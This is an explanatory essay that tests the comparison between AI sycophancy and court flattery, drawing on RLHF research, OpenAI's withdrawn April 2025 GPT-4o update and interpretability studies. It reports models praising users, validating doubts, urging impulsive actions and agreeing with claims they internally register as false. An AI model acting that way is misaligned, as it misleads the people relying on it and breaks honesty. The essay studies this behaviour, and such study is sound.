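# Where the comparison between AI sycophancy and court flattery breaks down

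## What is the court-flatterer comparison used to show?

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the evidence supports. To explain why it is dangerous, writers often compare the chatbot to a court flatterer, who praises or agrees with a ruler to gain or keep favour. Kings and emperors supposedly lost touch with reality because the people around them would not contradict them. If the comparison holds, ordinary people should start to go wrong in the same ways, because chatbots now treat anyone with a phone as courtiers treated rulers.

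In *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*, an essay for TIME, the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington (2026) likens AI models to the courtesans of royal courts, who used flattery to seduce and to gain status. (Most writers use courtiers for the comparison, who also sought status.) "Now we're all royals," she writes. She argues that users think the conversation is about solving their problem, while for the AI "the point is endless engagement", and that users come away less willing to admit a mistake.

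The historian Elizabeth Stice develops the comparison at more length in *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, published in Genealogies of Modernity. She takes two sixteenth-century handbooks for rulers, by Machiavelli and Erasmus, which agree about flatterers though they disagree about most things, and applies their warnings to chatbots. In her view, AI is "often an exact parallel" to the figure who would have served us at a medieval court. The one difference she sees is that most people used to meet very few flatterers, and now everyone has one that never tires.

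Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who covers delusions among chatbot users, uses a modern version of the court comparison. In *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025), an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain, she described celebrities and billionaires whose entourages call every idea brilliant, and said that a chatbot is a yes-man of your own. A reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports wrote that modern technology "has made bootlicking affordable for the middle class" and wondered whether such delusions resemble the madness of dictators who rename the months after their families.

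### What the term covers

Some AI sycophancy is agreement with factual errors, as when a user writes that he thinks Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees. Early research mostly measured this kind of agreement because anyone can check the answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) argues that such tests miss the more consequential cases. It uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming the user's actions, viewpoint or self-image rather than a factual claim.

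*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by much the same team, gives a good example. Someone left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins, then asked a Reddit forum whether that was wrong. One person replied that it was, because visitors to a park without bins should take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

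A model can affirm a user while disagreeing with her. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model answers that she did what was right for her, the model flatters her by contradicting her claim.

Researchers also use the word for several other behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied models giving way to a user's factual or logical error, while only 12 studied what courtiers were famous for, open praise of a person's abilities, character or work. A model's ranking can reverse depending on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and as the least on one that tests social sycophancy. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic)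 to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that conveys deference to the user, which courtiers were also expected to use, averaged 0.21.

"Sycophancy" has a narrower meaning in everyday use than in AI research. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from five dictionaries, and nearly all of them describe a person who seeks an advantage by praising the powerful. That definition includes both parts of the court comparison, a flatterer with something to gain and a target with power. The technical term leaves out both because, as Ye and colleagues note, recent researchers have largely dropped assumptions about motive and treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output.

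Rehani and colleagues started their rating scale with nine facets, including deference to authority and inauthenticity, and ended with three: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. For one item on the final scale, readers rate whether the chatbot "prioritized getting in A's good graces", where A is the user. But this rating records readers' impression of a conversation, and people can form that impression of a system that has no desires.

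### What the old writers feared

The tradition behind Stice's essay is much older than her two authors. In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an essay from about 100 AD on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, Plutarch observes that flatterers leave poor and obscure people alone, gather in great houses, and often bring down kingdoms. Huffington quotes the same essay but turns its premise around. If flatterers go only where there is something to gain, then ordinary people were safe because they were not worth flattering, and a machine that flatters everybody takes that protection away.

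In the traditional account, flattery works by enlarging the good opinion its target already has of himself. Machiavelli (1513), in *The Prince*, says that courts are full of flatterers because men are so pleased with their own affairs, and so deceived about them, that they can hardly defend themselves. Erasmus, in *The Education of a Christian Prince*, which he dedicated in 1516 to the future emperor Charles V, agrees with Plato that the most dangerous flattery is the kind people give themselves, because it leaves them vulnerable to others. According to Stice, the flattered prince comes to trust his own judgement in everything, so he makes bad decisions without a second thought and ignores obvious warnings.

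The idea that self-love makes people vulnerable to flattery is the part of the old account that applies most easily to chatbot users, because anyone can be vain. If the idea is right, princes differed from their subjects mainly in how many flatterers they attracted.

Erasmus also describes how flattery deprives a prince of correction, a harm that has little to do with vanity. He repeats a remark of the Greek philosopher Carneades that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Everyone else humours them, but a horse does not know whether its rider is a prince, and throws anyone who rides badly. Once the prince is grown, Erasmus continues, magistrates hold back their frank advice, physicians agree with him slavishly, and preachers phrase their reproaches to sound like compliments. Even a humble man would make mistakes in that position, because nothing would show him where he had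 gone wrong.

The comparison is also used to show how rulers come to depend on flatterers. Erasmus writes that flatterers, some of them slaves, "dominated the masters of the world". Stice describes a prince who first enjoys the flatterer's opinion of him, then adopts the flatterer's opinion of everything else, and ends as a follower. Machiavelli adds that a prince who listens to everyone is either overthrown by flatterers or changes his mind so often that he falls into contempt. Even recognizing the flattery may not help. Castiglione, in *The Book of the Courtier*, another Renaissance handbook, describes many people who clearly see the flattery but still love the flatterer and hate whoever tells them the truth.

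These warnings rest on anecdote. Erasmus claims that flatterers played the leading roles in every great tyranny one can read of, but he does not ask how many well-governed states had flatterers too. As an adviser writing to a prince, he also had a reason to stress how much depends on advisers, and his dedication praises the young Charles as more fortunate than Alexander the Great. The handbooks are more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence, because they name particular kinds of damage and suggest how each comes about, which psychologists can test.

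### Two inferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further similarity. The current version of the entry also discusses the value of analogies for suggesting ideas. A poor analogy does little harm in that role if someone then tests the idea. But Huffington and Stice use the comparison as an analogical argument. They start from a similarity few people would dispute, that chatbots and courtiers both give unearned praise, and draw conclusions about why it happens and where it leads.

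The comparison is used to support two conclusions, which need separate arguments. The first draws on courtiers' behavior to explain the model's. A courtier flatters because he wants something, and he stops when flattery no longer gets it for him or when a rival exposes him. If the model is like him, it too flatters for gain, and whatever restrained courtiers should also restrain it. Another commenter at Leiter Reports reasons this way, writing "Same problem; same rules" because professors and managers have always had students and employees who tell them what they want to hear, and language models do the same.

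The other inference is that, because constant praise spoiled the judgement of rulers, the constant praise chatbot users now get will spoil theirs as well.

Either inference could hold without the other. If hearing praise is enough to damage judgement, then why the model produces it makes no difference to the user, just as a poison does the same harm whether a murderer or a careless cook put it in the dish. A chatbot might also resemble a scheming courtier in every respect and still do little harm to a user who can check its praise against what his boss and spouse tell him and against his bank balance. But what a user believes about the flatterer's motive could change the effect, because people may give praise less weight when they know that its source has a reason to please. Castiglione's many willing victims suggest that this belief changes the effect less than one might hope.

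### Which differences matter

Any two things differ in countless ways, so there are many possible objections to comparing a chatbot to a courtier. The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to sort them by distinguishing horizontal relations, which hold between the two domains (the courtier praises, and so does the chatbot), from vertical relations, which connect properties within one domain (the courtier praises because he wants a post). Paul Bartha, whose work *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* discusses alongside hers, thought that earlier accounts relied too heavily on horizontal relations. He looked instead at the links between the shared properties and the property that the argument carries over.

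A difference between AI sycophancy and court flattery breaks the analogy only if it bears on the conclusion someone wants to carry over. To check this, we can ask what produced the result at court and whether the difference removes that cause.

A model has no body, which is a huge difference from a courtier but doesn't affect either inference. Neither Machiavelli nor Erasmus attributes the damage to courtiers' bowing and smiling, and Erasmus counts pictures, statues and honorary titles as tacit flattery in their own right. If a colossal statue could make an emperor vain, text on a screen can presumably do the same to a user.

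The same difference might still matter to another conclusion. Stice also argues that only embodied creatures who know they will die can be wise, and that no AI model could therefore replace the flatterer with a wise counsellor. That argument depends entirely on AI models' lack of a body, but this lack doesn't show that chatbot praise is harmless.

Unlike a courtier, a model seeks no office, and this difference may matter. Ambition explained why the courtier flattered. It also gave the prince a hold over him, since a man who wants promotion will speak frankly if frankness earns it. Without ambition, the inference from courtier to model loses its vertical link between motive and flattery, unless something else plays the same role. The obvious candidate is approval-based training, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate highly.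 The missing ambition seems irrelevant to the inference from ruler to user, as long as the praise is the same.

In Carneades's example, a horse does not flatter its rider because it cannot tell a prince from a commoner. A chatbot usually cannot tell them apart either, yet it praises both. Its praise therefore does not come from recognizing rank, and any explanation based on court flattery has to account for that.

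### The ruler's supposed symptoms

The inference from rulers to chatbot users also needs a definite list of symptoms, because otherwise any odd behaviour by a user would seem to confirm it. Four symptoms recur in the old warnings and their modern versions.

The most obvious effect of flattery is overconfidence, where the ruler rates his own judgement higher than his record warrants. An overconfident ruler often refuses advice, but a ruler may also refuse it because he finds the truth unpleasant, as the people Castiglione describes did. He may also let one favourite judge for him, which shuts out everyone else just as effectively.

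The third is a loss of perspective-taking, which means working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels. Modern writers raise this worry more clearly than Machiavelli, whose chapter on flatterers doesn't mention it. Stice doubts that anyone can learn from a sycophant that the world does not revolve around them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that sycophantic replies about a personal conflict were less likely than non-sycophantic ones to mention the other party or consider that party's perspective. But this finding concerns only the replies, and a user could read a one-sided answer and still understand the other side.

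The last symptom is false belief about the world rather than about oneself. Hill has this in mind when she connects yes-men with delusion, and so does the reader who thought of dictators and their calendars. It can occur without any of the other three. A modest ruler who welcomes advice and understands his subjects will still believe the harvest was good if everyone who reports to him says it was.

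## Does an AI model flatter for its own advantage?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes people who please too much according to what they hope to gain. The flatterer does it for money or the things money buys. The obsequious man also praises everything and opposes nothing, but he has no ulterior motive and thinks he ought not to cause pain to anyone he meets.

Aristotle faults both the obsequious man and the flatterer. The virtuous man also prefers to please, but he objects when someone is about to injure or disgrace himself and an objection would hurt only a little. An obsequious friend would let that person go ahead, which would do as much damage as keeping quiet for money.

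Writers who compare chatbots to courtiers usually have the flatterer in mind, as Huffington does when she says engagement is the real point of the conversation. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of harms and open questions for policymakers, describes a model that "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". This description also gives the model an aim, but the aim is approval itself, so the model is closer to Aristotle's obsequious man than to the flatterer.

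One possible sign of a motive is that the flatterer makes the first move. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that skilled human flatterers create their own openings, for example by steering the conversation to a subject that invites a compliment. Chatbots mostly agree with opinions or feelings the user has already revealed. A system without a plan would behave this way, but a system with a plan might also wait for an opening. How developers produce the behaviour is better evidence of whether there is a motive.

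### How a model learns to please

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers so that it replies as an assistant would. Approval-based training comes next. Suppose a user says he thinks vitamin C prevents colds and asks if he is right. The model generates two answers, one that agrees and one that corrects him, and a rater picks the one they think is better. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people tend to pick. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

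None of these steps requires the assistant to want approval, or even to represent the fact that someone is judging it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this procedure increases agreement with false beliefs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for approval-based training.) They use a standard model of choice, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, rA and rB:

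P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a larger gap brings the chance closer to 100%. If raters prefer A with probability p, the reward model fits their choices best when the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the next stage, the algorithm raises the assistant's average score but charges a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

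new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's score. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer about vitamin C 55% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the original model agreed with such users half the time and that β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The trained model therefore gives 7.4 agreeing answers for every correction, so it agrees about 88% of the time.

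With β at 1, the model would have agreed 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference. Cutting the penalty to a tenth of that, a β of 0.1, raises the odds of agreement to the tenth power. That value is not extreme, and Pandey (2026) used it in a real training run in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Although 45 in 100 raters wanted the correction, the slight preference for agreement has become a strong tendency in the model. To do the same, a courtier would have had to notice the king's slight preference and decide to act on it every time.

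By the same arithmetic, agreement would have fallen from 50% to about 12% if 55% of raters had preferred the correction. The starting point also matters. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would end at about 7%, because, as Shapira and colleagues show, there is little to amplify when the original model is already confident of its answer whatever the user thinks. Approval-based training therefore increases agreement most where the model was unsure.

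The example is simpler than real training, since it gives every agreeing answer the same score and assumes that the algorithm reaches the ideal result. When scores vary, training may not increase sycophancy even if raters usually prefer agreement. A comparison in which 99% of raters reject the agreeing answer produces a score gap of 4.6 against agreement, which offsets about 23 comparisons that agreement won by 55 to 45. Whether training increases sycophancy therefore depends on which answers real reward models score higher.

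Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected answers by score, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So reward models more often score correction higher, at least on questions with a checkable answer, and the push towards agreement comes from a large minority of cases.

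The preference for agreement starts with people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing data on human choices that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two explanations. Raters may like an answer that feels supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared mistakes account for much of the bias, it should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because the rater then has all the user's misconceptions.

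### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to GPT-4o's training, and the resulting model was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of a model update that began to reach users on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

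The update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This fits the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe, but OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the clicks.

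User approval helped to select the model's answers, and it also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the model. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had an interest in presenting the episode as a technical mistake rather than a commercial choice. But it also admitted that it overrode its own testers because users were pleased, and a company would not admit that to improve its image.

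In an earlier statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" is an odd word here, because a disingenuous person says something he does not believe, and OpenAI's explanation does not involve the model's beliefs.

### Complacent or sycophantic?

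*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) argues for dropping the word "sycophantic". The Greek original meant an informer, probably one who denounced people under Athenian laws about exporting figs. It later meant a deceiver and finally a servile flatterer. The paper argues that all three acted for a purpose, and that a language model has no purposes. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) also observes that the historical concept assumes human agency and motivation.

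Germani and Spitale propose "complacent" instead, meaning that a model tends not to question what users tell it because its training favoured agreement over correction. They set out three cases, according to what the developers intend:

- Developers who have no wish to flatter anyone produce a complacent model by accident, because agreeing is often the simplest way to get good ratings.
- Developers who do want to keep users comfortable and coming back exploit the same tendency. They are the sycophants here, and the model is their instrument.
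- Developers design against complacency by rewarding correction and penalising uncritical agreement.

The model's answers may be identical in the first two cases, so a user cannot use them to tell which case applies. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the model, because careless developers may need only better tests, while developers who profit from flattery need a reason to stop.

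The proposal puts responsibility in the right place, because people who think of the model as a character who chose to pander may blame the character and overlook the rewards. But "complacent" is a poor description of much that models do. A complacent adviser lets your mistakes pass, but he doesn't volunteer that your question was brilliant or urge you to act on an impulse, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did. The word also suggests self-satisfaction, a mental state that a model may lack just as it lacks ambition. Since researchers already use "AI sycophancy" to mean a pattern in output, the new word would mainly help readers who take the old one literally.

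Germani and Spitale also assume, rather than show, that models have no interests. The mathematics of approval-based training shows that heavy agreement can arise without a motive, which removes the usual reason for inferring one. But it cannot settle whether models have interests, because a system that did represent approval as a goal might give the same answers.

### The company's interest

One reply to Germani and Spitale is that the company, rather than the model, has the motive. Cheng and colleagues note that users prefer sycophantic answers, which gives developers a reason to keep them. Germani and Spitale accept much of this. They write that disagreement is costly where companies measure success by engagement and retention, and that treating complacency as a technical quirk hides the economic reason for it.

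The April update shows how hard it can be to assign a company to one of their cases, because a company can sincerely oppose flattery and still make decisions using a measure that rewards it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the company withdrew the updated model. But it had released that model because users in its tests liked it.

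Even so, a company's interest in retention explains less than a courtier's ambition does. A courtier who wants a province for his brother might praise the king's judgement of men in the week when the king is choosing governors. His ambition explains the subject and timing of his flattery. A company that wants subscribers to stay gains about as much from any answer that satisfies them. Its interest may explain why the model pleases people in general, but not why it told one user that vitamin C prevents colds.

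If a company trained its model to recommend a product or defend a policy, the model's flattery would serve a particular hidden aim, though still not the model's own. Users would then have to worry, as rulers did with courtiers, that the flattery was meant to influence them. The wish to retain users already creates this problem to a lesser degree, because it gives the company a reason to prefer answers that bring people back over answers that send them elsewhere for help.

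### Courtiers were selected too

Another reply is that flattery at court may not have needed much scheming either. A king who promotes the people whose company he enjoys will end up surrounded by people who please him, even if all of them are sincere. Some will have admired him from the start, and others, like Aristotle's obsequious men, will just dislike arguments.

Shapira and colleagues analyse a procedure with the same structure, called best-of-N. The model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, while the model itself does not change. If agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers, agreement becomes more common as N grows. They used this procedure to test their reward models, and it raised agreement on the prompts where those models favoured it. The same reasoning applies if we replace the answers with candidates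 for a post at court, and the reward model with the king.

This reply preserves much of the comparison. Selection by approval works the same way for courtiers and AI models, so it can produce flattery even if the model lacks a courtier's ambition, as it seems to. The history of courts therefore supports the argument that chatbots will flatter because we keep choosing the ones that please us.

The lesson about restraint applies less well to AI models. Even a courtier whom the king chose for his pleasant manner wanted promotion, but a model earns nothing during a conversation. Its habits come from rewards that the developer applied earlier, so a user has no promotion to offer it. The user can tell it to be critical, and it may comply, but the developer controls its rewards, as the king controlled the courtier's.

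The developer has very direct control over the model's training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change in reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. The change is a penalty subtracted from the score of every agreeing answer. In the vitamin C example, the penalty would be 0.20, exactly the size of the raters' bias, and agreement would return to 50%. In practice, the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement. This is difficult because users often only hint at their beliefs, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults.

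### Does the model know better than it says?

A courtier who calls a bad plan brilliant usually knows that it is bad. If models also represent the truth while saying something else, they resemble him in this respect, whether or not they gain from it, and calling them "complacent" obscures the resemblance.

A model's agreement with a falsehood doesn't show that it is flattering for its own advantage, because it may not know the answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures how much models conform relative to how uncertain they are. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reserves "sycophancy in the strict sense" for agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and includes only facts that the model judges correctly. Knowing here means only that the model answers correctly when nobody is pressing for another answer.

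*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of filter to compare three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement the model repeats a user's false claim, in genuine agreement it repeats a true one, and in sycophantic praise it compliments the user. The first two can look identical because both repeat the user's claim.

The behaviours differ inside the model. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity during each behaviour and subtracted the average activity when the behaviour was absent. The result is a direction in the space of possible internal states. In the early layers, or stages of processing, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost the same. By layer 25 they were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.07, where 1 means identical directions. Praise had its own direction throughout.

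They then added these directions to the model's activity. In Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 17 percentage points on average, while neither of the other two behaviours changed by much more than one point. So the model distinguishes true claims from false ones somewhere in its processing and then agrees with both, rather than applying a single tendency to say yes.

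Pandey tested more directly whether a model detects the user's error. In twelve open models from five companies, he looked for the attention heads, small components that move information between words, that mattered most when a model classified an isolated statement as false. Mostly the same heads mattered when a user pressed the model to accept a false claim. When he turned off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model detects that the user is wrong and agrees anyway.

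The stable accuracy is less reassuring than it looks. If these heads carry the signal that a statement is false, silencing them should make the model worse at spotting false statements, unless other parts of the model can also spot them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% before and after silencing, which is what guessing would give on true-or-false questions.

Pandey's evidence from retraining is stronger. Meta released two versions of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same base but different later training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the first version to 3.5% in the second, while most of the shared heads remained. Pandey also trained two smaller models on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer disagreed with the user's error. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, and the internal signal stayed much the same. The training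 seems to have changed how the models used the signal, much as a courtier might speak up once the king began to reward disagreement.

Pandey calls the pattern a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying. But he uses "lying" to mean an internal signal that separates true from false assertions, and he makes no claim about intent. A lie in the ordinary sense also requires the speaker to try to make someone believe it.

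*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account. It examines multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to affect the outcome around layer 12. The model retrieved an answer only after layer 16, and by then the opinion had biased the retrieval toward the user's answer. Disabling a small set of early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly.

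On this account, the user's opinion influences how the model reaches its answer, so the model does not first find the right answer and then suppress it. It is like a courtier who hears the king's view of a painting before he looks at it, and then sees what the king sees. Chen and colleagues think that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because he found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones.

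Chen and colleagues found something closer to concealment when the user only wrote that he didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the model was sure, without suggesting another answer. A largely different set of attention heads was involved, and several of them strongly encoded the original, correct answer. The researchers infer that these heads suppress that answer so that the model can give another.

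The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pandey looked for a sign that the user's claim is false, while Chen and colleagues looked for the moment when the model settles on an answer. A model could detect that a claim is false without retrieving the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also studied only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Even models of similar size can differ. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, and finds that one 12-billion-parameter model represents the two in a more unified way than an 8-billion-parameter model does.

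There is good evidence that some models contain information that conflicts with what they tell the user, at least about simple facts. This counts against Germani and Spitale's view that such systems have almost no internal pressure to scrutinise what users say. It does not show that the models have a motive for flattering, because training on approval can teach a model to agree even when it has an internal signal that a claim is wrong.

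We learn least from this research about insincere praise, the courtier's speciality. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also points out that few researchers have measured it. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not try to separate sincere from insincere compliments, so their results cannot show whether a model that calls a poem brilliant also represents it as mediocre. Opinions raise a similar difficulty. When Pandey tested contested claims with no factual answer, agreement involved many of the same heads but a direction unrelated to the one for factual error, so there may have been no known truth for the model to hide.

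### Flattery without a motive

If the model has no personal motive, the old warning that flatterers come to rule their masters loses much of its force, because it concerned people who used their influence for their own purposes, such as winning a province for a brother. A model that agrees because raters liked agreement has no such purpose. Unless its developer has given it one, it tends to lead the user further in the direction he was already going. He is then following his own idea rather than someone else's plan, though that can still be disastrous if he was about to stop taking his medicine.

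The lack of a selfish motive also removes a warning sign. People at court could ask what a man stood to gain from his compliments, and trust him more if he had nothing to gain. A user who asks this about a chatbot will find no ambition or grudge, and may conclude that its praise is impartial. It is impartial in a sense, but so is the praise of Aristotle's obsequious man, which is worthless as evidence because he praises everybody.

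A user can judge a model's agreement better by knowing how often it would have agreed if he had been wrong than by knowing that the company wants to keep its subscribers. The company's interest helps only a little, because it is the same whether the answer is correct or flattering. In the vitamin C example, the trained model agrees with false claims 88% of the time. Even if it agreed with every true claim, a user who thought his idea was 50% likely to be right should raise that to only 53% when the model agrees.

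## Does an AI model have anything like a courtier's rivals?

A king had help judging a flatterer's motives. Other people at court wanted the flatterer's place, and some would gladly tell the king that the man was lying to him. If chatbots resemble courtiers, rivals might restrain them too. But rivalry also drove courtiers to flatter harder, so it matters whether the rivalry AI models face exposes flattery or encourages it.

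### Exposing and outbidding

When Louis XIV began to govern for himself in 1661, his superintendent of finances, Nicolas Fouquet, courted him with a lavish party that included a new play by Molière. According to the memoirs of the abbé de Choisy, a contemporary, Fouquet also gave the king accounts that overstated spending and understated income. Each evening Louis showed them to Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who pointed out the false figures. Fouquet died in prison, and Colbert took charge of the finances.

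Colbert wanted Fouquet's power for himself. He had also managed the huge private fortune of the previous chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, which some historians think he protected by blaming Fouquet. But Colbert didn't have to be honest in general to be useful to Louis, because he could read accounts and stood to gain by finding the lies in Fouquet's.

Rivalry had the opposite effect in the Roman Senate under Tiberius. In 16 AD Libo Drusus, a young nobleman on trial for plotting against the emperor, killed himself. According to Tacitus's *Annals*, one senator then proposed banning Libo's bust from family funerals, and another wanted to stop Libo's relatives from using the name Drusus. Others called for days of thanksgiving, gifts to Jupiter, Mars and Concord, and a festival on the anniversary of his death. Tacitus writes elsewhere that senators competed to make the most degrading proposals,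 and that Tiberius used to mutter as he left that these men were ready to be slaves. Tacitus wrote about a century later and disliked Tiberius, but his dislike gave him little reason to invent the emperor's disgust.

The political scientist Xavier Márquez calls this kind of escalation "flattery inflation". It starts when a ruler or his informers treat praise as a sign of loyalty. Once every senator calls the emperor wise, doing so no longer distinguishes anyone, so an ambitious man calls him divine. The others have to follow, because a man who still says only "wise" now looks disloyal. This can happen even if nobody believes the praise and the emperor doesn't enjoy it.

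Colbert could show the king figures, and the king rewarded him for doing so. A senator who opposed the festival could not have proved it excessive and would have put himself in danger. Rivals are more likely to expose flattery when someone can check the claim and the ruler rewards the person who does.

### Yes-men without rivals

A subordinate may tell his boss what he wants to hear even if nobody is competing with him. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Canice Prendergast, 1993) explains this with an economic model in which a firm pays a worker to find something out but has no objective way to check his answer. The manager can only compare it with his own rough impression. Paying the worker more when the two match can encourage research, because both should be near the truth if he has done it. But if the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks, his pay depends on predicting the manager's impression,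 and his own research is only one clue to it.

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will cost $14 million, then hears a rumour that his boss expects about $10 million. Suppose also that the calculation, the boss's impression and the rumour are equally prone to independent errors, and that the engineer knows nothing else about the cost. His best prediction of the boss's impression is

report = 1/3 × own finding + 2/3 × rumour = $11.3 million

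The rumour counts for twice as much as the engineer's calculation because it differs from the boss's impression only by its own error, while the calculation differs by both the engineer's error and the boss's. The boss receives a figure close to his own and takes it as confirmation. If the rumour were exact, the engineer would report $10 million and have no reason to do the calculation.

Unlike Machiavelli's princes, the boss in this example need not be vain. He wants the truth, but the way he pays his workers discourages them from telling it. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform tends to centralise decisions.

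Ewerhart and Schmitz's *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* challenges the model by showing that a well-designed contract can induce the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Block's *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) disputes the model's importance, arguing that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which is not subject to market discipline.

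Prendergast's logic applies well to approval-based training. A rater who cannot check an answer will compare it with his own impression, and users often state their impressions in the prompt, which gives the model better information than a rumour would. Block's reply applies less well. A construction firm that relies on an estimate that is too low loses money on the bridge, but a company that sells agreeable answers loses money only if its customers notice the bad advice and blame the chatbot.

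### One voice in the conversation

A chatbot user usually hears from one assistant at a time, so no rival is present to gain by telling him that his business plan is worse than the chatbot suggested.

A model may have had candid rivals during training, when raters chose between answers that agreed with the user and answers that offered a correction. The user later sees only what the trained model writes, and so is like a king whose secretary hears both Fouquet and Colbert but admits only the one the secretary prefers.

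The companies that make the models are rivals, but they cannot do what Colbert did. Google doesn't see a user's conversation with ChatGPT, so it cannot point out any mistakes in it. It can only offer a product that the user might like better. Whether this rivalry helps users depends on what makes them switch products.

### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) advertised that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The company also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction.

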